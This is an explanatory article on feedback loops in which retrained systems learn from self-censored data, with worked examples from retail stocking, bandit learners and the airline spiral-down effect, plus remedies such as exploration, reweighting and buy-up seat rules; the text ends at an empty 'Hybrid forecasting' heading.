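# Self-censored data and downward spirals when systems learn from their own decisions

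## How a system's decisions shape the data it learns from

Many automated systems learn from records that their own decisions helped to produce. A bank fits its model of repayment to the loans it has made, a video site fits its model of taste to clicks on the videos it displayed, and an airline forecasts demand for full-price seats from the full-price seats it kept on sale. But the bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid (researchers call this the selective labels problem), the site has no clicks on videos it didn't display, and the airline has no count of travellers who wanted a full-price seat after none were left. If the operator refits the model on such a record and deploys the new version, an error in the old version can pass into the new one, and sometimes it grows.

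Several fields have studied this problem, mostly under different names. Operations researchers write about censored demand, machine-learning researchers about partial or bandit feedback, and psychologists about the "hot stove effect". Two terms describe what this work has in common. A retraining loop is a cycle in which a system acts, records the results, refits its model on them and acts again. Self-censored data are data missing some outcomes because the system's own earlier actions prevented anyone from observing them.

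### The loop, step by step

A compact version of the loop comes from Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, who study a learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest. In round $t$:

1. A case $x_t$ arrives: a customer, a loan application, a day's trading.
2. The current model $f_t$ predicts an outcome for every available action, and the system takes the action with the best prediction, $a_t = \arg\max_a f_t(x_t, a)$.
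3. The system records the outcome $y_t$ of that action, and of no other.
4. The operator refits the model to everything recorded so far, $f_{t+1} = \arg\min_f \sum_{s \le t} (f(x_s, a_s) - y_s)^2$.

The problem starts at step 3. An ordinary image classifier trains on photographs whose labels do not depend on its guesses, so a wrong guess shows up as an error. In the loop above, however, the sum in step 4 includes only actions that earlier versions of the model chose, so the prediction for an action the system never took can be badly wrong without adding to that sum.

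A shop that orders stock based on past sales is probably the simplest example. Suppose a greengrocer has $a$ kilos of cherries in stock and customers want $D$ kilos that day. The till records sales of $\min(D, a)$. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) analyse this problem in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*. If the shop knew how demand varied from day to day, the right amount to stock would be a percentile of demand. When a lost sale costs four times as much as a leftover kilo, the shop should stock enough to meet demand on 80% of days. But the shop doesn't know how demand varies, and a common shortcut in retail forecasting is to treat sales as demand.

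### Censoring, performative effects and model collapse

People often run together three ways in which a system's output can get into its own training data. The shop separates them fairly well.

When a customer wants cherries, finds the crate empty and goes home, the shop's sales data are censored, because the demand existed but the till didn't record it. If the same customer gets tired of empty crates and starts buying cherries elsewhere, demand itself has fallen. This is a performative effect, a change in people's behaviour or outcomes caused by deploying a model. The till may now record demand accurately on a day with plenty of stock, but its figures will still reflect the shop's earlier understocking. In both cases, the data are real sales to real people. If the shop instead copied its own forecasts into its sales records and trained the next forecaster on those, the problem would resemble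 model collapse, the degradation of language and image models that train on text or pictures generated by earlier models.

Unrecorded demand and lost customers need different remedies. One well-stocked day is enough to reveal demand that went unrecorded when the crate was empty. It does little about customers who have already left, because that day's sales reflect only the demand of those who still come.

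Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision alters. A decision can change who turns up (a sampling loop), what people are like (individual), what the system measures about them (feature), what happens to them (outcome), or which cases enter the training data (ML model). Censoring is the ML model loop, in which a case and its outcome join the training set only if the decision was favourable. The outcome loop gives the clearest example of a performative effect. A lender that expects a default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Pagan and colleagues use "performative prediction" more broadly, for shifts that any of the five loops can cause. The narrower usage, which requires a change in people's behaviour or outcomes,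 better separates the shop's two problems. Real systems often have both problems, and lending can plausibly set off all five loops.

### Self-correction, stall and spiral

Whether a retraining loop goes wrong depends on where it starts and on how the refit handles missing data.

Suppose daily demand for cherries is 8 kilos on half of all days and 12 kilos on the other half, and a shop's costs make it best to stock enough to meet demand on 80% of days. The right order is then 12 kilos. If the shop orders the 80th percentile of its recorded sales and starts with 15 kilos, it records sales of 8 and 12 and correctly orders 12. If it starts with 10 kilos, it records sales of 8 and 10 and orders 10 again every time. This is a stall, in which the decisions stay wrong but don't get worse. If the shop instead orders the average of its latest sales, starting with 10 kilos, it records 8 and 10 and orders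 9, then records 8 and 9 and orders 8.5, and the order keeps falling towards 8. This is a downward spiral, in which each round makes the decisions worse. The averaging rule would have ordered 10 every time if the shop had seen all the demand, so the whole decline comes from demand that the sales records leave out.

In *Censored Data Forecasting*, Pedregal and Trapero (2024) simulated a more realistic version over a year. Each day a forecasting program set the next day's stock at a chosen percentile of its demand forecast, the simulation capped sales at that stock, and the capped sales went into the next forecast. With a standard exponential-smoothing forecast, the stock level fell systematically after a stockout. A modified forecast that treated a sold-out day's sales as a lower bound on demand avoided this, and its accuracy hardly depended on how much stock the shop aimed to hold. Pedregal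 and Trapero concede that the collapse is not realistic as it stands, since any inventory manager would override such forecasts. That seems right for a shop where one manager can see the empty shelf, but it is less reassuring for systems that make thousands of small decisions that no person looks at.

More data of the same kind may not help. Kumar and Mouchtaki measure a rule by its worst-case regret, which is the extra cost a shop using it would bear, under the least favourable pattern of demand, compared with a shop that knew how demand varied. They studied a shop that had stocked 70% of the highest possible demand on most recorded days and had been fully stocked on a few. When the shop treated sales as demand, adding more of the 70% days often raised its regret, because they outnumbered the days that showed demand in full.

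In simulations by Pagan and colleagues of a recommender with 1,000 users, the outcome depended heavily on the type of loop. In the feature loop, new observations removed a measurement bias against one group. The ML model loop, the censoring case, corrected itself quickly for users with a strong interest in the item but much more slowly for the group with less interest, which rarely received the recommendation. The correction for that group happened only because noise in the data occasionally pushed a member over the threshold. In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed, so one group shrank from 504 members to 89 and remained at that level.

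### Why underestimates last longer than overestimates

A shop that overestimates demand for cherries can count what is left at the end of the day, but if it underestimates demand and sells out, it can't count the sales it missed. Almost any system that acts on its own estimates has the same asymmetry.

A learner chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is the better choice, with an average reward of 0.75. The learner tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing B if they tie.

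With probability 1/4 the first try of B pays nothing. B's average is then 0 and A's is 0.5, so the learner takes A. A pays 0.5, exactly as predicted, and no later refit changes anything. The learner loses 0.25 a round indefinitely while its predictions for the action it takes are perfect. If the first try of B pays 1 instead, B's average is too high, and so the learner keeps taking B and the average drifts down towards 0.75. The overestimate generated the data that corrected it. (Even on this path an early run of bad luck can push B's average below 0.5, after which the learner never returns. Counting those cases, the chance of ending up with A for good is one in three.)

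*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a similar example, also with a probability of 1/4, and attributes the failure to partial feedback rather than to the data arriving in sequence. A learner that saw the reward each option would have given in every round would soon correct its mistake about B.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. It can occur even when the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. The option's true mean is 0. An early average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after the ten extra samples, but an early average of −1 recovers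 only to an expected −2/3 after one. If the standard deviation is 1, the expected final average is −0.141 and about 59% of learners finish below zero, even though they all calculate their averages correctly.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general result that recorded averages tend to be too low when a procedure favours options with better results so far. Suppose two yes-or-no options with success rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are tried once each, and a third trial goes to whichever looks better (option 1 if they tie). The recorded success rate of option 1 is then too low by $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$ on average. When both true rates are 50%, the recorded rate averages 43.75%. This negative bias applies to an option that the analyst fixed in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*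 (2019) shows that the bias can become positive when the analyst picks the best-looking option afterwards, because that option is more likely to have been lucky. The recorded average of a system's current favourite may therefore be too high even while the averages of its rejects are too low.

A learner that only exploits can still recover from a wrong choice in some cases. Slivkins and colleagues worked out when this happens for problems with a finite set of possible payoff patterns. The learner recovers if the true payoff of any inferior option, combined with what the model already assumes about how options relate, is enough to show that the option is inferior. If the learner above knew that the averages of A and B add up to 1.25, then seeing A pay 0.5 would imply 0.75 for B, and it would switch back. Without such a link there can be a "decoy", an alternative pattern of payoffs that is correct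 about the option the learner keeps taking but wrongly ranks that option first. The learner then has some chance of staying with that option forever. Variety among cases can also help, because a model that shares parameters across cases may apply what it learns about an option from one customer to another. Large experiments have given mixed results, with learners that only exploit doing well in some of them.

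The experimentation that users do for their own benefit may not be enough to keep them from abandoning the better option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a model in which users arrive one after another, see all earlier results and make several choices each, so every user has a selfish reason to try things out early. In every instance of the basic two-option model, and for any fixed number of choices per user, the users still collectively gave up on the better option with positive probability.

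### Exploration

The direct remedy is exploration, which means taking some actions for the information they give, even though the current model does not rate them best. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks an option at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the option the model rates highest. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the learner in the example tries its lower-rated option about once in 20 rounds. Once it has settled on B, it loses an average of 0.0125 a round by trying A. A learner stuck on A loses 0.25 a round, twenty times as much.

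For the greengrocer, exploration means ordering more cherries than the forecast implies. Better statistics alone can solve part of the problem if the shop records which days it sold out. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from survival analysis, spreads the weight of each sold-out day over the days with higher sales. Kumar and Mouchtaki give an example of five days with sales of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of the maximum possible demand, where the days at 0.3 and 0.7 sold out. A shop that wants to meet demand on half of all days orders 0.5 if it treats sales as demand and 0.9 if it uses Kaplan–Meier. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) found that a different method that accounts for censoring also did better on Walmart retail data than methods that treat sales as demand.

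No estimator can recover demand above the highest stock a shop has held, and without exploration the worst-case regret of Kaplan–Meier levelled off after a few tens of observations. Replacing one of 50 ordinary observations with one from a fully stocked day cut that regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. These guarantees were computed for the least favourable demand, not measured in shops, so a typical shop could gain less.

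Exploration is unpopular for understandable reasons. Slivkins and colleagues point out that it burdens the present user for the benefit of later ones, that it takes engineering work and organisational support, and that a platform often cannot make people try things they don't want to.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

The other general tool works on data that a system has already collected. It requires the system to have recorded a propensity for each decision, meaning the probability $p_i$ with which it would take the action $a_i$ that it took in case $x_i$. To estimate how a new policy $\pi$ would perform, the analyst computes

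$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, y_i ,$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the new policy would take the same action. An action that the system takes in one out of five such cases gets a weight of five, so that each recorded instance stands in for the four that are missing. The same weights can go into the refit in step 4 of the loop.

Suppose a greengrocer has 100 regular customers and 100 newcomers, and a program sends vouchers to regulars with probability 0.8 and to newcomers with probability 0.2. Of the 80 regulars who get one, 40 use it, and of the 20 newcomers who get one, 2 use it. So 42% of recipients use their voucher, but this overestimates the share of customers who would use one if everybody got one, because the program favoured the people most likely to respond. Weighting each used voucher by the inverse of the customer's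 probability of getting one gives $(40/0.8 + 2/0.2)/200 = (50 + 10)/200$, or 30%. This is the correct share, since half of the regulars and a tenth of the newcomers would use a voucher.

The method depends on overlap, the condition that every action of interest has some chance of being taken in every kind of case. If the program never sends vouchers to newcomers, the estimate becomes $(40/0.8)/200$, or 25%, and it stays there whether 10% or 90% of newcomers would have used a voucher, because the formula counts every unobserved response as zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that even unlimited data do not correct this error. They also give a more harmful case, in which rewards lie between −1 and 0. A missing outcome then counts as the best possible one, and a policy worth −0.7 that puts 60% of its probability on untried actions can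 look as good as one worth −0.1. Whether untried actions look too good or too bad therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale.

Propensities close to zero also make the estimate vary widely between runs. Suppose the program sends each newcomer a voucher with probability 0.01, so that about one newcomer gets one. If that person doesn't use it, the estimate is 25%. If they do, their voucher counts as a hundred and the estimate jumps to 75%. The average over many repetitions is still the correct 30%, but no single run gives that figure.

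Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of handling missing overlap: forbidding untried actions, filling in predicted rewards for them, and allowing only policies that rarely use them. The last worked particularly well in their experiments. All three reduce the harm from missing overlap, but none supplies the missing outcomes. *DOLCE* (2025) raises a related objection to trimming and similar fixes, which usually change the population that the estimate describes. This is a problem if the purpose was to learn about the untried cases.

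A system that always takes its top-rated action has propensities of only 1 and 0, so reweighting its data cannot evaluate actions it didn't take. The system has to explore first, though not necessarily uniformly. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that recommends the ten best. Choosing at random among the ten items with the highest estimated appeal evaluated the policy as accurately with 1,000 observations as choosing at random among all 10,000 items did with 100,000. However, if an item's early estimate is too low to make the top ten, the narrower method never tries it.

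## The spiral-down effect in airline seat control

An airline's sales figures can understate demand for high fares even when every customer gets a seat, because someone who would have paid the high fare may buy a cheaper ticket if one is on sale. The airline then records one fewer high-fare customer than it had. After departure, it refits its forecast to those records and uses the new forecast to decide how many cheap tickets to sell next time. In revenue management, the field concerned with selling a fixed stock of seats or rooms at several prices, the spiral-down effect is the resulting decline, in which high-fare forecasts, the seats reserved for high fares and revenue all fall together.

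### Littlewood's rule

An airline sells seats on a single flight at a high fare $f_1$ and a low fare $f_2$. Holidaymakers tend to book early and business travellers late, so if the airline sells low-fare tickets to whoever comes first, it may have no seats left for the people who would pay most. It therefore sets a protection level $\ell$, the number of seats it reserves for customers who pay the high fare. It sells low-fare tickets while more than $\ell$ seats remain, then stops selling them.

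In 1972 Ken Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, found a simple rule for choosing $\ell$. Suppose the airline has reserved $\ell - 1$ seats and is considering one more. If it sells that seat now, it gets $f_2$ for certain. If it reserves the seat, it gets $f_1$ when high-fare demand $D$ reaches $\ell$, and nothing otherwise. Reserving is better as long as

$$f_1 \Pr(D \ge \ell) > f_2 .$$

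Let $H(\ell)$ be the forecast probability that high-fare demand is at most $\ell$. The airline should reserve the smallest number of seats $\ell$ for which $H(\ell) \ge \gamma$, where $\gamma = 1 - f_2/f_1$. This number is the $\gamma$-quantile of forecast high-fare demand. With a high fare of 1 and a low fare of 0.7, $\gamma$ is 0.3, and an airline that expects 75 high-fare customers, with the random variation of independent arrivals, reserves 70 seats. If the low fare were 0.25, $\gamma$ would be 0.75 and the airline would reserve 81.

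Eren and Maglaras (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, state the rule's assumptions: low-fare customers arrive first, each customer wants only one of the fares, and the number of customers in each group doesn't depend on how many seats the airline reserves. Under these assumptions, $H$ describes a fixed feature of the market, so the airline can learn it from past flights and use the rule to find the best protection level.

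Airlines could use these assumptions for a long time because cheap tickets came with conditions that business travellers disliked, such as a Saturday-night stay. In *Optimization of mixed fare structures*, Fiig, Isler and colleagues call the assumption of independent demand "questionable yet tolerable" for that period, but say it became almost completely invalid once low-cost carriers grew and fares with few or no conditions spread.

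### A spiral worked by hand

Now suppose that customers are flexible. They will pay the high fare if they have to, but they buy the low fare whenever it is on sale. A plane has 100 seats, the fares are 1 and 0.7, and exactly 90 flexible customers want to fly each time. The airline doesn't know this. It forecasts that high-fare demand will equal the last flight's high-fare sales. Because this forecast is a single number with no uncertainty, every quantile equals that number, so Littlewood's rule sets the protection level equal to the last flight's high-fare sales. The airline starts by reserving 60 seats for the high fare.

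| Flight | Protection level | Low-fare sales | High-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 78 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 75 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 72 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 69 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 66 |
| 6 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 63 |
| 7 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 63 |

If the airline had reserved every seat for the high fare, all 90 customers would have paid it and each flight would have earned 90. Instead, revenue falls to 63 per flight, the least these customers can bring in.

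The level drops by ten each time because the plane leaves with ten empty seats. With 100 flexible customers, high-fare sales would equal the protection level exactly, so the level would not change. With 110, ten people would ask for a high-fare ticket after the plane was full. If the airline counted them, it would see demand ten above its protection level and reserve more seats next time, until it stopped selling the low fare. The level would again stay the same if the airline counted only tickets sold.

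Real forecasters use data from more than one flight, which slows the decline in revenue. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) considers a flight with 60 seats, 50 flexible customers and fares of 400 and 100. The airline starts at the best possible protection level and forecasts from all past flights. Because $\gamma$ is 0.75, the level drops only when three quarters of all recorded flights have the lower figure, and each step takes about four times as long as the one before. Revenue still falls from 20,000 to 5,000 by the 257th flight. With weekly departures, that takes almost five years, so the airline could attribute the decline to another cause.

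A narrower gap between the fares removes most of this delay. In the 100-seat case, $\gamma$ is 0.3, so the level moves once three in ten of the figures are lower. An airline that used its full record in that case would reach the lowest revenue on the ninth flight instead of the sixth.

### The general model

Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) built a general model of this loop in a conference paper, *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. Their journal article of the same title (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives conditions under which the loop spirals down. Their market can contain customers who buy only the high fare, those who buy only the low fare, and flexible customers, but the airline's model leaves out the flexible ones.

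On flight $k$ the airline uses the protection level $L_{k-1}$ that it chose after the previous flight. It then observes a quantity $X_k$ that it takes to be high-fare demand. This may be the number of high-fare tickets sold, or it may include people who asked for one after the plane was full. The loop has three parts:

$$\Pr(X_k \le x \mid \text{past flights}) = G(L_{k-1}, x)$$

$$\hat H_k = \varphi_k(\hat H_0, X_1, \dots, X_k)$$

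$$L_k \in \hat H_k^{-1}(\gamma)$$

The first line describes the market, where $G(\ell, x)$ is the probability of observing at most $x$ when the airline reserves $\ell$ seats. The second is the forecasting method, which turns an initial forecast and all observations so far into a new forecast, and the third is Littlewood's rule.

When some customers are flexible, no single $H$ can match $G(\ell, \cdot)$ at every protection level $\ell$, because $G$ depends on $\ell$ and the airline's $H$ does not. The airline's model is therefore misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes the world correctly.

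Nothing has to be wrong with the forecasting. As Eijken retells the theory, it covers methods that are good in a particular sense: if the distribution of the observations settles down, the forecast approaches that same distribution. So if the loop settles at some level $\ell^*$, then (leaving aside jumps in $G$) that level must satisfy

$$\ell^* \in G(\ell^*, \cdot)^{-1}(\gamma).$$

At such a level, the forecast matches the sales that the level produces, so the airline sees no reason in its records to change anything. The condition doesn't depend on how much revenue $\ell^*$ earns. In the 100-seat case, the airline always observes ten fewer high-fare customers than the number of seats it reserved for them, or none, so only a level of zero satisfies the condition.

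### When the level falls

The theorems give different conditions for different forecasting methods. In the simplest case, every flight has the same number of flexible customers and the airline forecasts from all its past observations. If there are fewer customers than seats, the protection level never rises, and it reaches zero after a finite number of flights, whatever the fares.

When the number of flexible customers is random, the same method can raise the level only after a flight on which demand met or exceeded the plane's capacity. If demand never fills the plane, the level can only fall or stay the same.

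For two other common methods, the direction depends on the fares. Both results assume that the mean of the observed quantity equals the current protection level. This is roughly true when a plane has as many flexible customers as seats, the case in which the airline stalled in the version without randomness.

Suppose first that the airline fits a normal distribution with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. It averages its observations and adds the appropriate multiple of $\sigma$, so $L_k = M_k + \sigma\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)$, where $M_k$ is the average so far and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Some algebra then gives

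$$\mathbb{E}[L_k \mid \text{past flights}] = L_{k-1} + \frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)}{k}.$$

If the low fare is more than half the high fare, $\gamma$ is below one half and $\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)$ is negative. The airline therefore reserves a little less than average demand, which is sensible for a single flight. But the mean of its observations then drops to the level it just set, and it reserves a little less than that for the next flight. The steps shrink as $1/k$, but their sum diverges, so the level keeps falling (in practice, to zero). With fares of 1 and 0.7 and a standard deviation of 10, the level is expected to drop by 5.2 seats after the first flight, a further 2.6 after the second and about 27 in total after a hundred. If the low fare is less than half the high fare, the level rises for the same reason. This can also lead to bad decisions, since an airline that reserves the whole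 plane turns away everyone who can afford only the low fare.

An airline that fits an exponential distribution reserves $M_k \ln(f_1/f_2)$ seats, and the expected level is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k \mid \text{past flights}] = \left(1 + \frac{\ln(f_1/f_2) - 1}{k}\right) L_{k-1}.$$

The level converges to zero if $\ln(f_1/f_2)$ is less than 1, meaning that the low fare is more than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the high fare.

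Real fares probably meet these conditions often. In the six-fare structure used for simulations in *Pricing Challenges*, an MIT lecture (Belobaba, 2006), every fare is at least 64% of the one above it. However, the theorems cover only two fares, and the assumption about the mean is made for convenience and would hold in a real market only by chance.

Eijken tried the three methods in simulations that drop that assumption. The plane had 100 seats and an average of 100 customers. Half of the customers were flexible, a quarter would buy only the high fare, and a quarter would buy only the low fare. With fares of 1 and 0.7, the level started at its best value of 58 and fell under every method. With the normal forecast it fell all the way, and revenue dropped by about 7% within five flights. The loss was much smaller than in the 100-seat case above because only half of the customers could switch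 to the cheaper ticket. When the low fare was much lower, the normal and exponential forecasts pushed the level up, as the theorems predict, but forecasting from the full record still drove it down.

### How much retraining adds to a wrong model

A misspecified model can cost money even if it is never retrained. An example by Kleywegt and colleagues separates this loss from the loss caused by retraining. A plane has 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. The revenue manager believes that an average of 75 low-fare customers arrive first, followed by 75 high-fare customers. In fact, 50 customers who want only the low fare arrive first, then 50 who would buy at either fare, then 50 who want only the high fare.

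The manager's model gives a protection level of 70. The best level is 95, which Littlewood's rule would also give if the manager counted the flexible customers as high-fare demand, for an expected high-fare total of 100. With each group at its average size, a level of 95 earns 98.5 and a level of 70 earns 91, so using the wrong model once costs about 8% of revenue.

Kleywegt and colleagues then simulated a manager who learns from the data. In each of ten runs of 2,000 flights, the manager started with all 100 seats reserved and adjusted the level after each flight according to the number of high-fare tickets sold. The level fell to the worst possible value, where low-fare and flexible customers fill the plane at the low fare, for a revenue of about 70. Ignoring the sales figures would have earned the manager far more.

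This example mixes two faults, because the manager's records miss both the high-fare customers who bought a cheaper ticket and those who found the plane full. On average 150 people want 100 seats, so nearly every flight sells out, and once the cheap tickets are gone, high-fare sales can't exceed the number of seats reserved for them. If the manager also counted the people turned away at the high fare, recorded demand would be about 100 and the number of reserved seats would settle near 95, because the customers who want only the low fare come first and use up the cheap seats before the flexible customers appear.

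### Why more data and better records can fail

Counting the customers whom an airline turns away can help on an overfull flight, but it doesn't help in the case with 90 customers, because the airline turns nobody away. The airline has a complete list of everyone who wanted to fly and what each of them bought. Its data are still self-censored, because by keeping the low fare on sale it prevented itself from finding out how many low-fare buyers would have paid the high fare.

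Eren and Maglaras similarly separate the problem of interpreting sold-out flights from the problem that each protection level affects the next forecast. Their method solves the first. Like the better stock forecasts, it treats sales on sold-out flights as a lower bound on demand, and it fits the most spread-out (maximum-entropy) distribution that agrees with the record. Suppose the right level is 35 and the airline reserves 30. The airline sells out more often than it should, refitting the distribution assigns some of those flights higher demand, and the level rises. Eren and Maglaras prove that the level converges to the best one when each customer wants only one fare.

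However, the airline must be able to tell whether demand for a flight exactly matched the seats or exceeded them. Otherwise it may end up one seat short, unless it sometimes tries a different level. Apart from that, unrecorded demand alone need not cause a spiral, just as in the shop.

Data from more flights doesn't solve the problem of flexible customers. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of high-fare sales at the protection levels the airline has used, and the airline then mistakes that estimate for demand. An ordinary check of forecast accuracy would make the system look better even as its results got worse. In the 100-seat case, the forecast is ten too high on each of the first six flights, while revenue falls or stays at its minimum. On the seventh flight, the airline forecasts zero high-fare sales and makes none, so the error is zero.

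A single informative flight may not correct the airline's estimate, although one well-stocked day was enough for the greengrocer. If the airline reserves all 100 seats once, it sells 90 high-fare tickets, which is the correct measure of high-fare demand. It then reserves only 90 seats and offers the other ten at the low fare, and ten of the same 90 people buy them. High-fare sales fall to 80, and the decline begins again. Learners with a correct model can also get stuck, because their actions stop producing informative data. This airline, by contrast, had informative data but misread them because its model cannot represent a customer who would buy either ticket.

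### Evidence from airlines

Some practitioners knew about the effect before there was a theory of it. Boyd, Kambour and Tama demonstrated it by simulation at a revenue management conference in New York in 2001, and Kleywegt and colleagues credit them for it. According to Eren and Maglaras, their work showed that many common methods of forecasting and of correcting for sold-out flights lead to a spiral. Weatherford found in 2002 that most rule-of-thumb corrections don't prevent it. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still lists the spiral among the harms of treating fare classes as independent.

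For real airlines, the evidence that the conditions for the spiral exist is much stronger than the evidence that the spiral happens. The first condition is that customers take the cheapest ticket on offer. *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model*, by Cao, Kleywegt and Wang, shows bookings for one flight with eight fare classes. When all eight were on sale, the cheapest took more than 60% of bookings, and the second cheapest took fewer than the class above it. When the airline closed the cheapest class, the second cheapest took more than 60%. Demand for a fare class evidently depends on what else is on sale, and the airline's $H$ leaves this dependence out. Because these figures are shares of bookings, they don't show how many people moved up a class and how many gave up on the flight.

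In a simulated market from Belobaba's lecture, with two airlines and fares from $125 to $425, removing all ticket conditions and advance-purchase rules cut revenue by 45%. A standard seat-control method, a multi-fare version of Littlewood's rule, then earned only 0.1% more than selling to whoever came first, compared with 6.7% to 11.8% more under the other sets of conditions. The spiral doesn't account for all of the 45%, because an airline loses money when customers can avoid the high fare, even if its forecasts are perfect. Belobaba notes that very few real markets had completely unrestricted fares, and that many airlines were overriding their systems by hand.

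In *Choice-Based Revenue Management*, Vulcano, van Ryzin and Chaar (2010) worked with a major US airline and fitted models of customer choice to its bookings on routes between New York and Florida. They then used the models to simulate different ways of controlling seats. Controls that took choice into account earned on average between 1.4% and 5.3% more than existing practice, depending on the market, although in some cases the confidence interval included zero. This difference estimates the cost of ignoring choice, including choice between different flights, but it doesn't show how much of that cost built up through retraining.

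*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed look inside an airline. A large US airline gave the researchers its internal forecasts, its pricing code and two years of data on nearly 300,000 flights over 470 routes. They found that 91% of customers bought the lowest available fare. Yet neither the pricing program nor the department that forecast demand accounted for customers switching between products. The program's code had hardly changed in 25 years.

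The airline's analysts knew that the program tended to set prices too low, so they inflated the forecasts they gave it. On average the forecasts were 15% above actual demand, with the gap shrinking from nearly 25% about twelve weeks before departure to 8% close to departure. According to the airline's own demand models, if the program had sold at the lowest fare available to it, 98% of the flights in the sample would have been priced so low that raising the price would have increased revenue. After the analysts' adjustments, 38% of flights were priced that low.

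On every route, these analysts did roughly what Pedregal and Trapero expected of an inventory manager. Their adjustments make an undisturbed spiral hard to observe, because a forecast that people keep raising may never fall far enough to show one. Hortaçsu and colleagues did not test for a spiral, and the low prices had other causes too, such as the program's failure to account for the daily revisions it would make to its decisions. Their data do show that an airline with a misspecified model and mostly price-driven customers relied on people to correct its output. Years earlier, researchers had proposed forecasts that separate price-driven customers from the rest, and fare adjustments that account for customers who switch to cheaper tickets.

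## Repairs to airline forecasts and the revenue they recover

An airline caught in a spiral can repair its forecast of high-fare demand, the rule that turns the forecast into a protection level, or both. To compare these options, consider the flight with 100 seats, fares of 1 and 0.7, and 90 flexible customers. The best decision earns 90 per flight, and the unrepaired loop ends up earning 63.

### Unconstraining

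Unconstraining means estimating how many bookings a fare would have received if the airline had not stopped selling it. One simple method uses the pace of past bookings. Suppose 60% of a fare's bookings arrived at least three weeks ahead on flights where it stayed on sale until departure. If the fare has 30 bookings on another flight when the airline closes it three weeks ahead, the airline estimates demand as 30/0.6, or 50. A more elaborate method, expectation maximisation, starts from a guess at the mean and spread of demand. It replaces each booking count that was cut off by a closure with the average demand above that count implied by the guess, then recalculates the mean and spread and repeats until they barely change.

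In *Better unconstraining of airline demand data in revenue management systems*, Weatherford and Pölt (2002) compared six unconstraining methods on simulated bookings and found that expectation maximisation was one of the two most robust. When 60–80% of the records were cut off, the two best methods estimated average demand to be 20–80% higher than naive methods did. They also calculated, using real bookings from a major US airline, that better unconstraining could raise revenue by 2–12%.

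In the case with 90 flexible customers, however, unconstraining recovers no revenue. The airline never stops selling the high fare, so only its record of low-fare demand is incomplete. A perfect estimate of that demand on the first flight would be 90. Adding the 50 high-fare sales, the airline would count 140 customers, when only 90 people wanted to fly. Littlewood's rule doesn't use the low-fare figure, so the protection level still drops from 60 to 50.

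### Seat rules that allow for buying up

Another repair changes the seat rule instead of the forecast. Suppose a customer who can't get the low fare buys the high fare with probability $q$. Cooper and Li (2012), in *On the Use of Buy Up as a Model of Customer Choice*, study an airline that uses this kind of model and updates its estimates from flight to flight.

If the airline sells the customer a low-fare ticket, it gets $f_2$. If it refuses, it gets $f_1$ when the customer buys up. When the customer leaves instead, the seat is still there for someone else, and it earns $f_1$ if high-fare demand $D$ reaches the protection level $\ell$. The airline should therefore refuse if

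$$q f_1 + (1-q) f_1 \Pr(D \ge \ell) > f_2, \quad\text{or}\quad \Pr(D \ge \ell) > \frac{f_2 - q f_1}{(1-q) f_1}.$$

Here $D$ must include other refused customers who buy up. Some well-known publications get the formula wrong. *Comment on Modified Fare Ratio in a Two-Class Static Revenue Management Model* corrects it and credits the right version to a 1990 paper by Brumelle and colleagues.

With fares of 1 and 0.7, an airline following the ordinary rule reserves a seat if the chance of selling it at the high fare is above 70%. If half of the customers who are refused the low fare buy the high fare instead, that threshold falls to 40%. If more than 70% of them do, the airline should never sell the low fare.

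How much this helps depends on the airline's estimate of $q$. With 90 flexible customers, the true value is 1. An airline that estimates $q$ above 0.7 closes the low fare and earns 90. An airline that estimates it at 0.5 sees the same decline as before, because its forecast is a single number and gives the same protection level at any threshold. Suppose the airline instead fits a normal distribution, under the same conditions in which its protection level drifted down at these fares. The level then drifts up once the airline estimates $q$ above 0.4. In either case, the airline becomes more cautious about selling low-fare seats, but its high-fare forecast doesn't improve.

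### Hybrid forecasting

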